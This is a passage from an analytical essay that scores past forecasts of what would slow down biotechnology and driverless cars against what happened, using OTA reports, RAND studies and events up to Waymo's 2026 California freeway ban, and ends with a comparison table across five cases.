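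The second period had two hits, two false alarms and two misses, so both ratios are 50 per cent. Because only four obstacles were named, changing the verdict on one would move precision by 25 percentage points. The chip obstacle is the most doubtful hit, because Jorgenson and colleagues described it as one scenario and did not predict it. Gordon's warning about diminishing returns was the most useful of the four, but he did not date it. An investor who checked it in 2003, after two years of very rapid growth, would have had good reason to dismiss it, but it began to come true about a year later.

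## Biotechnology, from the late 1970s to the 2000s

In 1982 regulators in the United States and Britain approved human insulin made by bacteria. Scientists at Genentech, a small Californian company, had inserted the genetic instructions for insulin into the bacteria. Investors expected much more from such companies. When Genentech first sold shares to the public in 1980, the price rose from $35 to $89 in twenty minutes.

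Investors in biotechnology hoped that small companies that stayed close to basic science, and were free of the old drug firms' habits, would produce many new medicines and vast profits. Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School described these hopes in *Can Science Be a Business?* (Harvard Business Review, 2006). By then, the companies had attracted more than $300 billion in capital, but as a group they had barely begun to make money.

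The best contemporary source is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress until 1995. It reported on biotechnology in 1981, 1984 and 1991, and its 1984 report is closer to an official list of obstacles than anything in the earlier cases. The cutoff date of 1991 is rather late for judging foresight about the industry's first decade, because by then OTA was already calling many early claims premature. The 1981 and 1984 reports are therefore the evidence for whether anyone foresaw the slow start, while the 1991 report counts as foresight only in what OTA wrote about the years that followed.

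### Supply and demand in 1981

In 1981 OTA thought the new techniques would help medicine mainly by ending shortages. It counted 48 human hormones that engineered microbes might produce. Doctors used only ten, partly because researchers could not get enough of the other 38 to test. OTA had a good precedent for expecting cheaper production to matter. According to *The Pharmaceutical Industry*, a chapter of the 1981 report, older genetic methods had produced a bacterium that made over 100 times as much of the leukaemia drug L-asparaginase, and the cost of a course of treatment fell from nearly $15,000 to about $300.

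But OTA also warned that a plentiful substance might have no medical use, and that even a useful one might not sell. Its example was interferon, a protein that many people then hoped would cure cancer. OTA expected sales of tens of billions of dollars a year if interferon worked against both cancers and viral diseases, but far less if it worked against only one or two viruses. Interferon came to be used for hepatitis, multiple sclerosis and a few cancers, an outcome between the two cases but much closer to the second. This was grade 2 foresight, since OTA explained why supply would not be enough but did not say how often the substances would disappoint.

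The forecasts for chemicals were bolder. By crude estimates, the effect of biotechnology would be billions of dollars a year for dozens of chemicals within 20 years. OTA thought microbes might eventually make $15 billion worth of chemicals, and that this production might employ between 30,000 and 75,000 people.

### The ten factors of 1984

OTA's 1984 report compared the United States with Japan, West Germany, Britain, Switzerland and France. *Framework for Analysis* introduces the comparison and lists ten factors that might decide which country succeeded. The table shows how much weight OTA gave each factor and what worried it about the American position.

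| Factor | Weight | Concern about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and tax incentives | Most important | New firms may not raise enough for trials and production |
| Government research funding | Most important | Basic research is losing support, and shared industrial problems get very little |
| Trained staff | Most important | Plant molecular biologists and production engineers are scarce |
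| Health, safety and environmental regulation | Moderate | Unclear rules on releasing engineered organisms may deter firms |
| Patents and trade secrets | Moderate | Some points need clarifying, but protection is the best in the world |
| Links between universities and industry | Moderate | Very little, as they seem to work well |
| Antitrust law | Least important | Uncertainty may discourage joint research |
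| Technology transfer, investment and trade | Least important | Export controls may delay sales |
| Government targeting of the industry | Least important | Foreign programmes may tip a close contest |
| Public perception | Least important | An accident could provoke a strong reaction |

OTA's most specific warning was about production. In 1983 the federal government spent $511 million on basic research in biotechnology but only $6.4 million on problems the whole industry shared, such as how to grow engineered microbes in large tanks. OTA feared this imbalance would create a bottleneck. It expected Japan to be the most serious competitor because Japan had more production engineers and more experience with fermentation.

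OTA wanted to know which country would win, so it looked for factors that differed between countries. An obstacle that held every country back equally, such as the difficulty of understanding human biology, could not affect the ranking. As a result, none of the ten factors covers the chance that a promising substance will fail in patients.

OTA's report also made some of the best-dated forecasts in any of these cases. It expected the first industrial uses within five to ten years, in medicines, animal products and speciality chemicals. Microbes could already make some bulk chemicals, such as ethanol, at a reasonable cost, but OTA expected bulk chemicals to take at least 20 years because the chemical industry had low profit margins and had built its interlocking plants around petroleum. As in steam-driven factories, the obstacle was old plant that still worked. The bulk chemicals forecast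 was grade 4 foresight, and it was correct, because most bulk chemicals still came from petroleum in 2004.

OTA's forecast of the industry's finances was less accurate. It thought the new firms might need another five to ten years, until sometime between 1989 and 1994, before they could finance themselves. Wilan's *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals* reports Pisano's finding that the combined operating income of all public biotechnology companies did not rise above zero until 2002.

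### The view from 1991

Fifteen drugs and vaccines from biotechnology had reached the market by 1991, and their American sales in 1990 were about $2 billion. Only a fifth of the companies that OTA surveyed made a profit. OTA blamed slow product development on unforeseen technical problems, delays at regulators and patent offices, and difficulty with large-scale production and with getting meaningful results from clinical trials. The stock market crash of 1987 had also shut off new share offerings for about 18 months.

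Cetus, one of the industry's most admired companies, shows how a disappointing clinical trial could hurt a company. It raised $115 million in 1981, in what was then the largest initial public offering in Wall Street's history. It put much of its effort into interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates the immune system. In 1990 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declined to recommend the drug for kidney cancer without more evidence. The next year Chiron, another biotechnology company, bought Cetus for $660 million. The FDA approved interleukin-2 in 1992.

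OTA expected more trouble of this kind, at least for investors. About 100 biotechnology products were in human trials, and it thought developing them might cost another $5 to $10 billion, or $50 to $100 million each. If three in ten succeeded, each success would cost about $170 to $330 million. *US Biopharmaceutical Finance and the Sustainability of the Biotech Boom* (Lazonick and Tulum, 2009) cites a later estimate that a new biological drug cost an average of $1.24 billion in 2005 dollars. The later figure covers all of development and adds a charge for the years that investors wait for their money, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, OTA had probably underestimated the cost of testing.

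### The "myth of the biotech revolution"

In 2004 the British researchers Paul Nightingale and Paul Martin argued that the biotechnology revolution in medicine had not happened. GMWatch, a website that campaigns against genetically modified food, reproduces their summary in *The myth of the biotech revolution* (2004). Nightingale and Martin compared several measures of output with spending on research and found that none had kept pace. In their view, biotechnology was spreading slowly and incrementally, as earlier medical technologies had, and governments had based their policies on wildly optimistic expectations. Hopkins, Martin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about significant new products in a longer 2007 study, also titled *The myth of the biotech revolution*.

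Counting products doesn't show how much they helped patients. *Disappointing biotech* (2005), by Silvio Garattini and colleagues at the Mario Negri Institute in Milan, tried to measure this for the 61 biotechnology medicines that European regulators approved between 1995 and 2003. It judged 15 of them, about a quarter, to be real therapeutic innovations. It is hard to tell whether that share is low without the same figure for conventional drugs, many of which differ little from their predecessors.

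Pisano found from company accounts that the 293 publicly traded American biotechnology companies had revenues of $35.8 billion and an operating income of $2.5 billion in 2004. Excluding Amgen, the largest, they had revenues of $25.2 billion and lost $2.1 billion. He also told *strategy+business* that he had found biotechnology companies no more productive in research than the old drug firms. Consistent with this, PharmTech reports that biotechnology had supplied 22 per cent of the drug industry's new molecules since 2005 and took a quarter of its research spending.

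Profits may be a poor measure of a young industry. American accounting rules treat most research as a cost in the year it takes place, so a company investing heavily for the future can look unprofitable, much as a company redesigning its work looks unproductive in the J-curve. Biotechnology companies spent $30.4 billion on research in 2008, or 43 per cent of their revenues. GEN (2007), a trade publication, reported that the combined net income of the five leading companies rose from $1.8 billion in 2003 to $6.4 billion in 2005. But those five were about 0.3 per cent of the industry's firms, and after thirty years, investment for the future is a less convincing explanation for the other firms' poor profits.

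The economist Cockburn objected to measuring the drug industry's productivity by comparing the number of new drugs with research spending. Companies may have been trying to treat harder diseases, and a few very good drugs can be worth more than many mediocre ones. He thought productivity had probably fallen less than the simple counts suggested.

### Why faster discovery did not bring many more drugs

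Biotechnology let researchers find and make new substances much faster, but they still had to test whether each one helped patients. The sceptics' main explanation is that this testing, rather than the supply of new substances, had been holding medicine back.

In simplified form,

new drugs per year = candidates tested per year × share that succeed

Suppose a company can afford to put ten drug candidates a year into human trials, and one in ten succeeds. It produces one new drug a year. New laboratory methods then give it 30 promising candidates a year instead of ten. It can still afford to test only ten, so its output stays at one drug a year unless the new methods also help it choose better candidates. If the new candidates act on poorly understood proteins, the success rate might fall to one in 15, and the company would produce only two drugs every three years.

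The effect on speed is also small. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, halving discovery time shortens the whole process from 12 years to 10.

Pisano explained the low success rate by comparing a drug with a computer chip. A chip designer knows exactly what system the chip must fit and can ask other engineers to adjust the parts around it. A drug has to work in a body that scientists only partly understand, that varies between patients, and that nobody can redesign, so drug development is still largely trial and error.

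*Timelines of translational science* argues that the stages before clinical trials may be limiting progress. It cites complaints from the FDA and a presidential advisory council that too few good drug candidates were reaching trials. The council blamed a lack of validated targets, meaning proteins that researchers have good reason to think will affect a disease. This account can be reconciled with a bottleneck in the clinic, because biotechnology supplied many possible targets but little evidence about which ones mattered, and the most convincing evidence comes from trials in patients.

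Pisano also blamed the way the industry was organised. Developing a drug took ten years or more, but venture capitalists wanted their money back in about three, and alliances with large drug companies lasted less than four on average. Almost every new idea got its own company, which had to learn drug development from the beginning. When a trial failed, most of what the researchers had learned was lost. In 1984 OTA had considered the large number of small, venture-funded companies America's greatest advantage. Both could be right, since such companies may be good at starting research but struggle to finish it. But OTA had thought the danger was a shortage of venture capital, while Pisano thought venture capital was part of the problem.

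Lazonick and Tulum explain that investors put up with the losses because they did not have to wait for a drug as long as others would buy their shares. Affymax, a Californian company, sold 2.1 million shares to the Japanese drug maker Takeda for $10 million in February 2006. When Affymax went public ten months later, Takeda's stake was worth $63 million, although Affymax had no product on the market. Lazonick and Tulum add that the government paid for much of the underlying science.

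Affymax hoped its anaemia drug would be approved in 2010. The FDA approved it in 2012, and the company recalled it less than a year later after some patients had fatal allergic reactions.

### Crops in America and Europe

In 1984 OTA reported that work on plants was going faster than anyone had expected three or four years earlier. It thought scientists might soon transfer resistance to pests and weedkillers into important crops, because these traits seemed to depend on few genes. It expected faster growth, better photosynthesis and the ability to take nitrogen from the air to take longer, because they were genetically complex. The forecast was accurate. Companies began to sell modified soybeans, maize and cotton on a large scale in 1996, and nearly all of these plants resisted insects or weedkillers. Forty years after the forecast, wheat that could take nitrogen from the air was still not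 on sale.

American farmers adopted the new seeds quickly. Soybeans that tolerate weedkiller covered 17 per cent of the country's soybean land in 1997, 68 per cent in 2001 and 94 per cent in 2014. Electric motors took about twenty years to achieve a comparable rise in their share of factory power. The seeds required hardly any complementary investment, because farmers planted them with the same machinery and sold the crop to the same buyers.

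In Europe, buyers objected to genetically modified food. The first shiploads of modified American soybeans arrived in 1996, a few months after the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Many Europeans no longer trusted officials who told them food was safe. Supermarkets withdrew modified ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union approved no new modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Even in the early 2020s, only Spain and Portugal grew them commercially. But Europe's farmers kept feeding their animals imported modified soybeans, so the resistance was strongest where shoppers could see the product on a label.

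OTA had put public perception in the lowest group of its ten factors, perhaps partly because an earlier alarm had passed. In the 1970s scientists had worried about creating dangerous microbes and accidentally letting them escape, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* reported that OTA's 1981 study found these fears mostly groundless. In 1984 OTA thought an accident could revive these fears. It expected public opinion to matter more in the United States than in Europe or Japan, because Americans had taken more part in arguments about genetic research.

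The resistance came in Europe, without an accident involving biotechnology. Nobody in 1984 could have predicted the beef crisis, but there were better clues by 1991. OTA's chronology from that year records that a West German court stopped construction of a test plant for engineered insulin in 1989, and that the country passed a law on gene technology in 1990. Germans had gone to court over a medicine that diabetics needed, so a forecaster might have asked how they would react to a soybean that mainly benefited American farmers.

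### The case for a longer clock

Defenders of biotechnology reply that the sceptics stopped counting too soon. Their strongest evidence is monoclonal antibodies, which are identical copies of an antibody that binds to one chosen protein. Scientists first made cells that could produce them in 1975, and the FDA approved the first antibody drug in 1986. The early antibodies came from mice, and patients' immune systems often attacked them, so researchers spent years learning to make antibodies that were mostly or wholly human. The FDA approved its fiftieth antibody drug in 2015, 29 years after the first, and its hundredth six years later.

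Antibodies also help with validation. MIT Technology Review's *Antibody Drug Revival* explains that blocking a protein with an antibody is one of the quickest ways to find out whether the protein matters. If it does, a similar antibody may become the drug.

Merck's pembrolizumab, an antibody that helps the immune system attack many kinds of cancer, had sales of about $29.5 billion in 2024. This is close to what OTA had imagined for interferon in 1981, although it comes to only about $8.5 billion in 1981 prices. There was a huge market for a protein that worked against many cancers, but that protein was not interferon, and it took more than thirty years to arrive.

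Biotechnology companies have also contributed more than the "myth" suggests. According to a study summarised by Policy & Medicine, they discovered 18 per cent of 252 drugs that the FDA approved from 1998 to 2007 and took over another 16 per cent from universities.

Some researchers think the wait was normal. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* compares the growth of research on each technique with the dates of the drugs that came from it. It finds that successful cancer drugs usually appeared only after the underlying research had matured to a certain level, and calls the delay predictable. But the researchers already knew when the drugs had arrived when they built the model. To show that the delay was predictable, someone would have to use the model on techniques that have not yet produced any drugs.

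Judging biotechnology over a longer period answers the claim that the revolution was a myth. There was still a slowdown, because the promoters had not told investors they would have to wait until 2015.

### The genome forecasts of 2000

In June 2000 scientists announced a first draft of the human genome. President Clinton said it would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases. Francis Collins, who led the public sequencing project, expected genetic diagnosis of diseases within ten years and the first treatments perhaps five years after that. He thought medicine would be completely transformed in 15 or 20 years.

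These forecasters had an advantage over OTA because they could look back on twenty years of biotechnology. Companies that sold access to genetic data had already been through a boom, and Pisano says their business model was becoming less viable by 2001.

Ten years later the results looked poor. According to Project Syndicate's *Old Methods for New Drugs*, spending had risen but the number of medicines resulting from genome research had not. Tests could identify many rare inherited disorders, but common diseases such as diabetes turned out to involve a great many genes, each with a small effect. The FDA approved only 18 new drugs in 2007, compared with more than 50 in 1996.

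Approvals then recovered and reached 59 in 2018. *The endless frontier?* connects part of the improvement with biomarkers, measurable signs such as a mutation in a tumour that doctors use to identify the cancer patients a drug is likely to help. Collins's date for the first treatments was also quite accurate. In 2003 researchers linked a gene called PCSK9 to very high cholesterol, and in 2015 the FDA approved two antibodies that block the protein it encodes. His forecast of a complete transformation was much too early. He was right about how long a good idea would take to become a drug, but there were fewer good ideas than he expected.

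### Scoring the Office of Technology Assessment

The table scores the obstacles that OTA named up to 1991. It leaves out university links, which OTA did not consider a problem, and foreign targeting, which threatened America's lead rather than the technology.

| Obstacle or friction | Who named it | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New substances may not help patients | OTA, 1981 and 1991 | 2 | Hit |
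| Young firms cannot pay for the later stages | OTA, 1984 and 1991 | 4 | Hit, but lasted longer than expected |
| Chemical plants depend on petroleum | OTA, 1984 | 4 | Hit |
| Complex plant traits are hard to transfer | OTA, 1984 | 2 | Hit |
| Regulation is slow or unclear | OTA, 1984 and 1991 | 2 | Hit |
| Large-scale production is difficult | OTA, 1984 and 1991 | 3 | Hit, but secondary |
| The public may turn against the technology | OTA, 1984 | 1 | Hit, but in the wrong place |
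| Basic research loses federal support | OTA, 1984 | 2 | False alarm, removed by larger budgets |
| Trained specialists are scarce | OTA, 1984 | 2 | False alarm |
| Patents are slow or unclear | OTA, 1984 and 1991 | 1 | False alarm |
| Antitrust law discourages joint research | OTA, 1984 | 2 | False alarm |
| Export controls delay sales | OTA, 1984 | 2 | False alarm |
| Small firms and impatient investors scatter what the industry learns | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
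| Each technique needs decades of research before it yields many drugs | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |

Seven hits, five false alarms and two misses give a precision of 58 per cent and a recall of 78 per cent. The most generous verdict was to count OTA's prediction about public opinion as a hit. OTA predicted an American reaction to an accident, but the reaction came in Europe and without an accident. If that prediction counts as a false alarm and the European reaction as a separate miss, precision falls to 50 per cent and recall to 67 per cent.

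Some drugs were difficult to produce. In 2001 and 2002, thousands of patients had to wait for Enbrel, an arthritis treatment, because its maker could not produce enough. But such shortages affected drugs that had already succeeded, and far more candidates failed in trials.

Most of the ten factors that OTA ranked in 1984 proved minor. Antitrust law, export controls and foreign targeting mattered as little as OTA expected, and Japan did not overtake the United States. Patents, trained staff and university links caused less trouble than their higher rankings implied. Finance, regulation and public perception became lasting obstacles. OTA had put finance in its top group, regulation in the middle and public perception at the bottom, so a reader who used the ranking to decide which obstacles to worry about would have done no better than by choosing at random.

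## Driverless cars, 2013 to 2026

A driverless car is an application of artificial intelligence, not a general-purpose technology, since it does one job, moving people and goods by road. The case is still useful because researchers published detailed lists of barriers while the cars were prototypes, and those lists can now be checked against more than ten years of results.

The cutoff date is the end of 2016. By then, Google had tested its cars for more than a million miles on public roads, and most large carmakers had similar projects, but no company offered the public regular rides without an employee ready to take over.

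### Two lists of barriers

Fagnant and Kockelman (2015), in *Preparing a nation for autonomous vehicles*, estimated that driverless cars could save 21,700 lives a year in the United States once they made up 90 per cent of the market. The two transport engineers then described six barriers:

- the cost of the equipment
- certification by states whose rules might conflict
- lawsuits, liability and public distrust
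- attacks by hackers
- the privacy of travel records
- missing research on how the cars would affect traffic and cities

Cost was the barrier they could quantify. A prototype's equipment usually cost more than $100,000, while America's best-selling cars cost between $16,000 and $27,000. They calculated a buyer's return from cheaper fuel, insurance and parking, and from time freed from driving. At $100,000, a buyer who saved $10 a day on parking and valued each hour in the car at $10 would only just recover the money over 15 years. At $10,000, the same buyer would earn 68 per cent a year. They cited an estimate that the price would probably not fall that far for at least ten years.

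Fagnant and Kockelman chose these barriers mainly from the standpoint of consumers and regulators, and set technical feasibility aside. Elsewhere in the paper they mention that fog and snow interfere with sensors, and that a computer has trouble telling a cardboard box from a block of concrete, but neither problem is on the list. A year earlier, John Leonard, an expert on autonomous driving at MIT, had complained in MIT Technology Review's *Urban Jungle a Tough Challenge for Google's Autonomous Cars* (2014) that he and other academics constantly had to fight the assumption that only legal and regulatory problems remained.

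In 2014 the research organisation RAND published *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, a guide for policymakers that drew on about 30 interviews with carmakers, technology firms and officials. It covers most of the same legal and commercial worries, but calls perception of the environment the biggest challenge to reliable driving. Each kind of sensor has its own weaknesses, and bad weather can defeat several kinds at once. Cars also relied on stored maps, which somebody had to make and keep up to date.

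RAND singled out roadworks as "particularly difficult to negotiate". Signs vary from site to site, the surface can change suddenly, and the road no longer matches the map. The guide also warned about cars that share the driving with a person. Such a car has little value unless the person can do something else during the journey, but to be safe it needs that person to be able to take over within seconds.

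Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, openly acknowledged its cars' limits. "I could construct a construction zone that could befuddle the car," he said in MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014). He agreed that the car would not notice a police officer at the roadside waving for traffic to stop, because it detected pedestrians only as moving columns of pixels. Google had not yet driven the cars in snow, and it had mapped a few thousand of the millions of miles of road in the United States.

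### Launch dates and doubts

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin predicted in 2012 that Americans could experience driverless cars within five years. Around the same time, Volvo and Nissan said they planned to have commercially viable autonomous driving in several models by 2020. Fagnant and Kockelman added five years to these dates for prices to fall, and concluded that the cars might reach the mass market by 2022 or 2025. An earlier draft of their paper had used only Brin's date and said the cars might be "commonplace by 2022".

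Specialists were less hopeful. In July 2014 the organisers of a conference on autonomous driving asked the 500 experts there when they would trust a fully robotic car to take their children to school. According to MIT Technology Review, most said not before 2030, about 20 per cent said not until 2040 at the earliest, and roughly a tenth said never. Several thought the cars might be limited for decades to places such as campuses and construction sites. Leonard stood by his prediction that he would not see a self-driving taxi in Manhattan in his lifetime.

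Nissan softened its forecast at the same conference, promising only that its cars would handle selected tasks, such as parking and freeway driving, by the end of the decade. Urmson wanted the technology ready by the time his 11-year-old son turned 16, in about 2019, but he called this a personal deadline.

### How many miles prove a car safe

Carmakers hoped to show that their driverless cars were safe by driving them a long way. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to go. America had 1.09 traffic deaths for every 100 million miles driven in 2013, so even a dangerous car could go a long way without causing one.

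The simplest test assumes that the cars kill nobody. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 – F)ⁿ. The confidence, C, that the cars are at least as safe as the benchmark is therefore

C = 1 – (1 – F)ⁿ

which gives

n = ln(1 – C) ÷ ln(1 – F)

To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is below the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to drive ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 – 0.0000000109), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of getting that far without one. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

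A real fleet would have some fatal crashes, which would make the test much longer. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, a company would have to observe about 96 deaths ((1.96 ÷ 0.2)²). At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Measuring injury and crash rates would take far fewer miles, because injuries and crashes are more common.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
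|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nothing goes wrong in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The true rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| A rate 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving them before sale. They recommended other methods, such as simulation and pilot projects, but warned that some uncertainty would remain when the cars went into public use.

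One objection is that the calculation treats the car as a complete unknown. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher argues that nobody would build such a car without extensive precautions, so the miles add to confidence that engineers already have. Suppose a car is either half as deadly as human drivers or twice as deadly. Someone who thinks these equally likely needs about 281 million miles without a death to become 99 per cent sure that the car is the safer kind. Someone who starts out 90 per cent sure needs about 147 million. The prior evidence almost halves the distance, but it is still very long, and the researcher agrees that strong claims remain hard to prove.

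### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

One night in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at her phone. Uber suspended its tests and sold the driverless division in 2020.

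General Motors' subsidiary Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In October 2023 a human driver there hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. RAND had advised that a car with a fault must be able to get itself to a safe place, but here the attempt to do so caused further injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024. Ford and Volkswagen had closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

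Google's project, renamed Waymo, grew slowly at first and then quickly. It opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

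On 11 November 2026 California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV called this "an imminent hazard to public safety". TechSpot's *Waymo pulls driverless cars from highways nationwide after California ban* notes that the order also covers driverless testing, which could make it harder for Waymo to show it has fixed the problem.

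Waymo then paused all its freeway rides for the second time that year. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California*). Its taxis kept running on city streets. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet (Carscoops, November 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

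### Roadworks, police and proof

Unusual situations delayed the cars more than anything else on the lists. The two problems behind California's order are almost exactly the ones Urmson described in 2014. Google was already working on the problem of roadworks by then. That July, Urmson had shown a video of a prototype driving through a construction zone and stopping for a man with a stop sign. Twelve years later the cars could handle roadworks well enough to run a large taxi service, but not reliably enough to satisfy the DMV. Fagnant and Kockelman mentioned construction zones only in a list of situations that Nevada wanted companies to document.

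None of these sources contains a prediction that driverless cars would cause trouble for firefighters. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief complained that the cars were blocking her crews. Engineers had considered whether a car would detect a person giving it instructions, but a car can also block crews by stopping when its software cannot determine what to do.

Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not settle whether the cars were safe, but regulators did not wait for proof. Waymo opened its Phoenix service long before it had driven 275 million miles. It collected most of its evidence while carrying paying passengers, which is close to the pilot projects that Kalra and Paddock had recommended. The results also match their table. Waymo's 270 million miles are more than enough to show a 20 per cent improvement in injuries, and an 82 per cent improvement takes even fewer miles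 to show. The distance is far too short for a precise comparison of deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over it at the average American rate. The difficulty of proving safety slowed the spread of the cars mainly by making companies expand one city at a time.

Fagnant and Kockelman expected people to hold driverless cars to a much higher standard than human drivers. California issued its order despite the low rate of injury crashes, which seems to support their prediction. RAND thought governments should allow the cars once they were better than the average human driver. But an average over all of a company's driving is weak evidence of whether its cars are safe near a crew working on a freeway.

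### Cost, liability and conflicting rules

Cost mattered much less than either list suggested because Waymo sold rides instead of cars. Suppose the equipment adds $100,000 to the price of a car. An owner who drives 10,600 miles a year, the American average that Fagnant and Kockelman used, would pay about 63 cents a mile for it over 15 years. A taxi that gives 20 rides a day for five years spreads the same sum over 36,500 rides. That is $2.74 a ride, compared with $5 for a driver who earns $15 an hour and takes 20 minutes per ride.

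Fagnant and Kockelman simulated shared driverless cars in Austin, Texas, and found that each could replace about ten private cars. RAND suggested that manufacturers could sell driving as a service, which might help them manage their liability. Neither concluded that the price of a private car might matter less if people shared cars or bought rides.

Taxi companies still had to pay for years of development. RAND warned that earlier attempts at automated driving had failed for lack of a viable business model. General Motors gave up on Cruise partly because a taxi business would take much more time and money to build.

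Conflicting state rules turned out to be a small problem, and they helped at first because companies could start in states that welcomed them, such as Arizona. A single regulator's power to withdraw its permission was a larger problem. California's order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Hacking and privacy worries have not noticeably delayed the cars so far, although a larger fleet would be a more attractive target for hackers. Many of RAND's interviewees feared that the government would let other devices use the radio frequencies it had reserved for cars to communicate with each other. The government opened more than half of those frequencies to other devices in 2020, but driverless cars continued to rely on their own sensors.

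### The score and the timing

The table pools everyone who named an obstacle before the end of 2016.

| Obstacle or friction | Who named it | Grade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misreads unusual situations | RAND; experts surveyed in 2014 | 3 | Hit |
| Roadworks confuse the cars | RAND; Urmson | 2 | Hit |
| Cars miss signals from police | Urmson | 2 | Hit |
| Detailed maps are laborious to make and update | RAND; MIT Technology Review | 2 | Hit |
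| Snow and heavy rain defeat the sensors | RAND | 2 | Hit |
| Human supervisors stop paying attention | RAND | 2 | Hit |
| Test driving cannot prove safety | Kalra and Paddock | 3 | Hit, but regulators did not insist on proof |
| People hold the cars to a higher standard | Fagnant and Kockelman | 2 | Hit |
| No business model pays for the technology | RAND | 2 | Hit |
| Regulators hesitate to approve cars without drivers | Nevada official in MIT Technology Review | 1 | Hit |
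| Equipment costs too much for car buyers | Fagnant and Kockelman; RAND | 3 | False alarm, avoided by taxi fleets |
| State rules conflict | Fagnant and Kockelman; RAND | 2 | False alarm |
| Liability deters manufacturers | Fagnant and Kockelman; RAND | 2 | False alarm |
| Hackers attack the cars | Fagnant and Kockelman; RAND | 2 | False alarm so far |
| Travel records threaten privacy | Fagnant and Kockelman; RAND | 2 | False alarm so far |
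| Cars lose their radio frequencies | RAND | 2 | False alarm |
| Research on the effects of the cars lags behind | Fagnant and Kockelman | 1 | False alarm |
| Cars obstruct fire crews | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |
| A company loses a regulator's trust after an accident | Nobody quoted | – | Miss |

Ten hits, seven false alarms and two misses give a precision of 59 per cent and a recall of 83 per cent. The first three hits overlap, and counting them as one lowers precision to 53 per cent and recall to 80 per cent. The verdict on weather rests partly on where Waymo chose to operate, since it rarely snows in any of the five areas where the company had offered freeway rides.

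RAND's list had six hits and six false alarms, and named half of the frictions. Fagnant and Kockelman's section on barriers contains seven of the obstacles in the table, but only one was a hit, or two if their worry about certification is scored more generously. Their list did badly mostly because it left out technical obstacles, which caused most of the delay.

The companies' dates were too early. Waymo gave rides to some families in Phoenix in 2017 with an employee at the wheel, so Brin's forecast could be counted as correct on a lenient reading. But the public couldn't ride in a driverless taxi until 2020, and then only in one suburban area. No carmaker was selling a driverless car in 2020. The mass market that Fagnant and Kockelman thought possible by 2022 or 2025 is still far off, since the 270 million miles that Waymo analysed are less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in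 a year.

The most pessimistic experts, who expected driverless cars to stay on campuses for decades, were also wrong, since the cars provide half a million rides a week on city streets. RAND repeated predictions that fully driverless cars would arrive within five to 20 years, a range that includes 2020 but is too wide to plan around. The majority who said in 2014 that they would not trust a robotic car with their children before 2030 may turn out to be about right.

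## What the cases share, and how they compare with larger tests of old forecasts

In all five cases, informed people named most of the things that later slowed the technology down. The table lists the counts, with two rows for business computing because its two disappointments needed separate cutoff dates.

| Case | Cutoff date | Frictions named | Frictions missed | False alarms | Did anyone estimate the delay? |
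|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power | About 1905 | 6 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Containers | End of 1967 | 6 | 2 | 5 | Yes, and New York's forecast for 1975 was roughly right |
| Computing, late payoff | About 1970 | 5 | 2 | 3 | No |
| Computing, slowdown after 2004 | End of 2001 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Only as a range for growth over ten years |
| Biotechnology | 1991 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Yes, correctly for bulk chemicals but too hopefully for profits |
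| Driverless cars | End of 2016 | 10 | 2 | 7 | Yes, with dates that ran from 2017 to never |

Across all the rows, precision is 36 ÷ 60, or 60 per cent, and recall is 36 ÷ 49, or 73 per cent. The recall figure overstates what most of the writers foresaw individually, because nearly every row pools several people who noticed different things. McKinsey's 1968 survey and RAND's guide to driverless cars each named half the frictions or fewer. Only OTA named most of them by itself, and it took three reports over ten years.

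### Cost and compatibility

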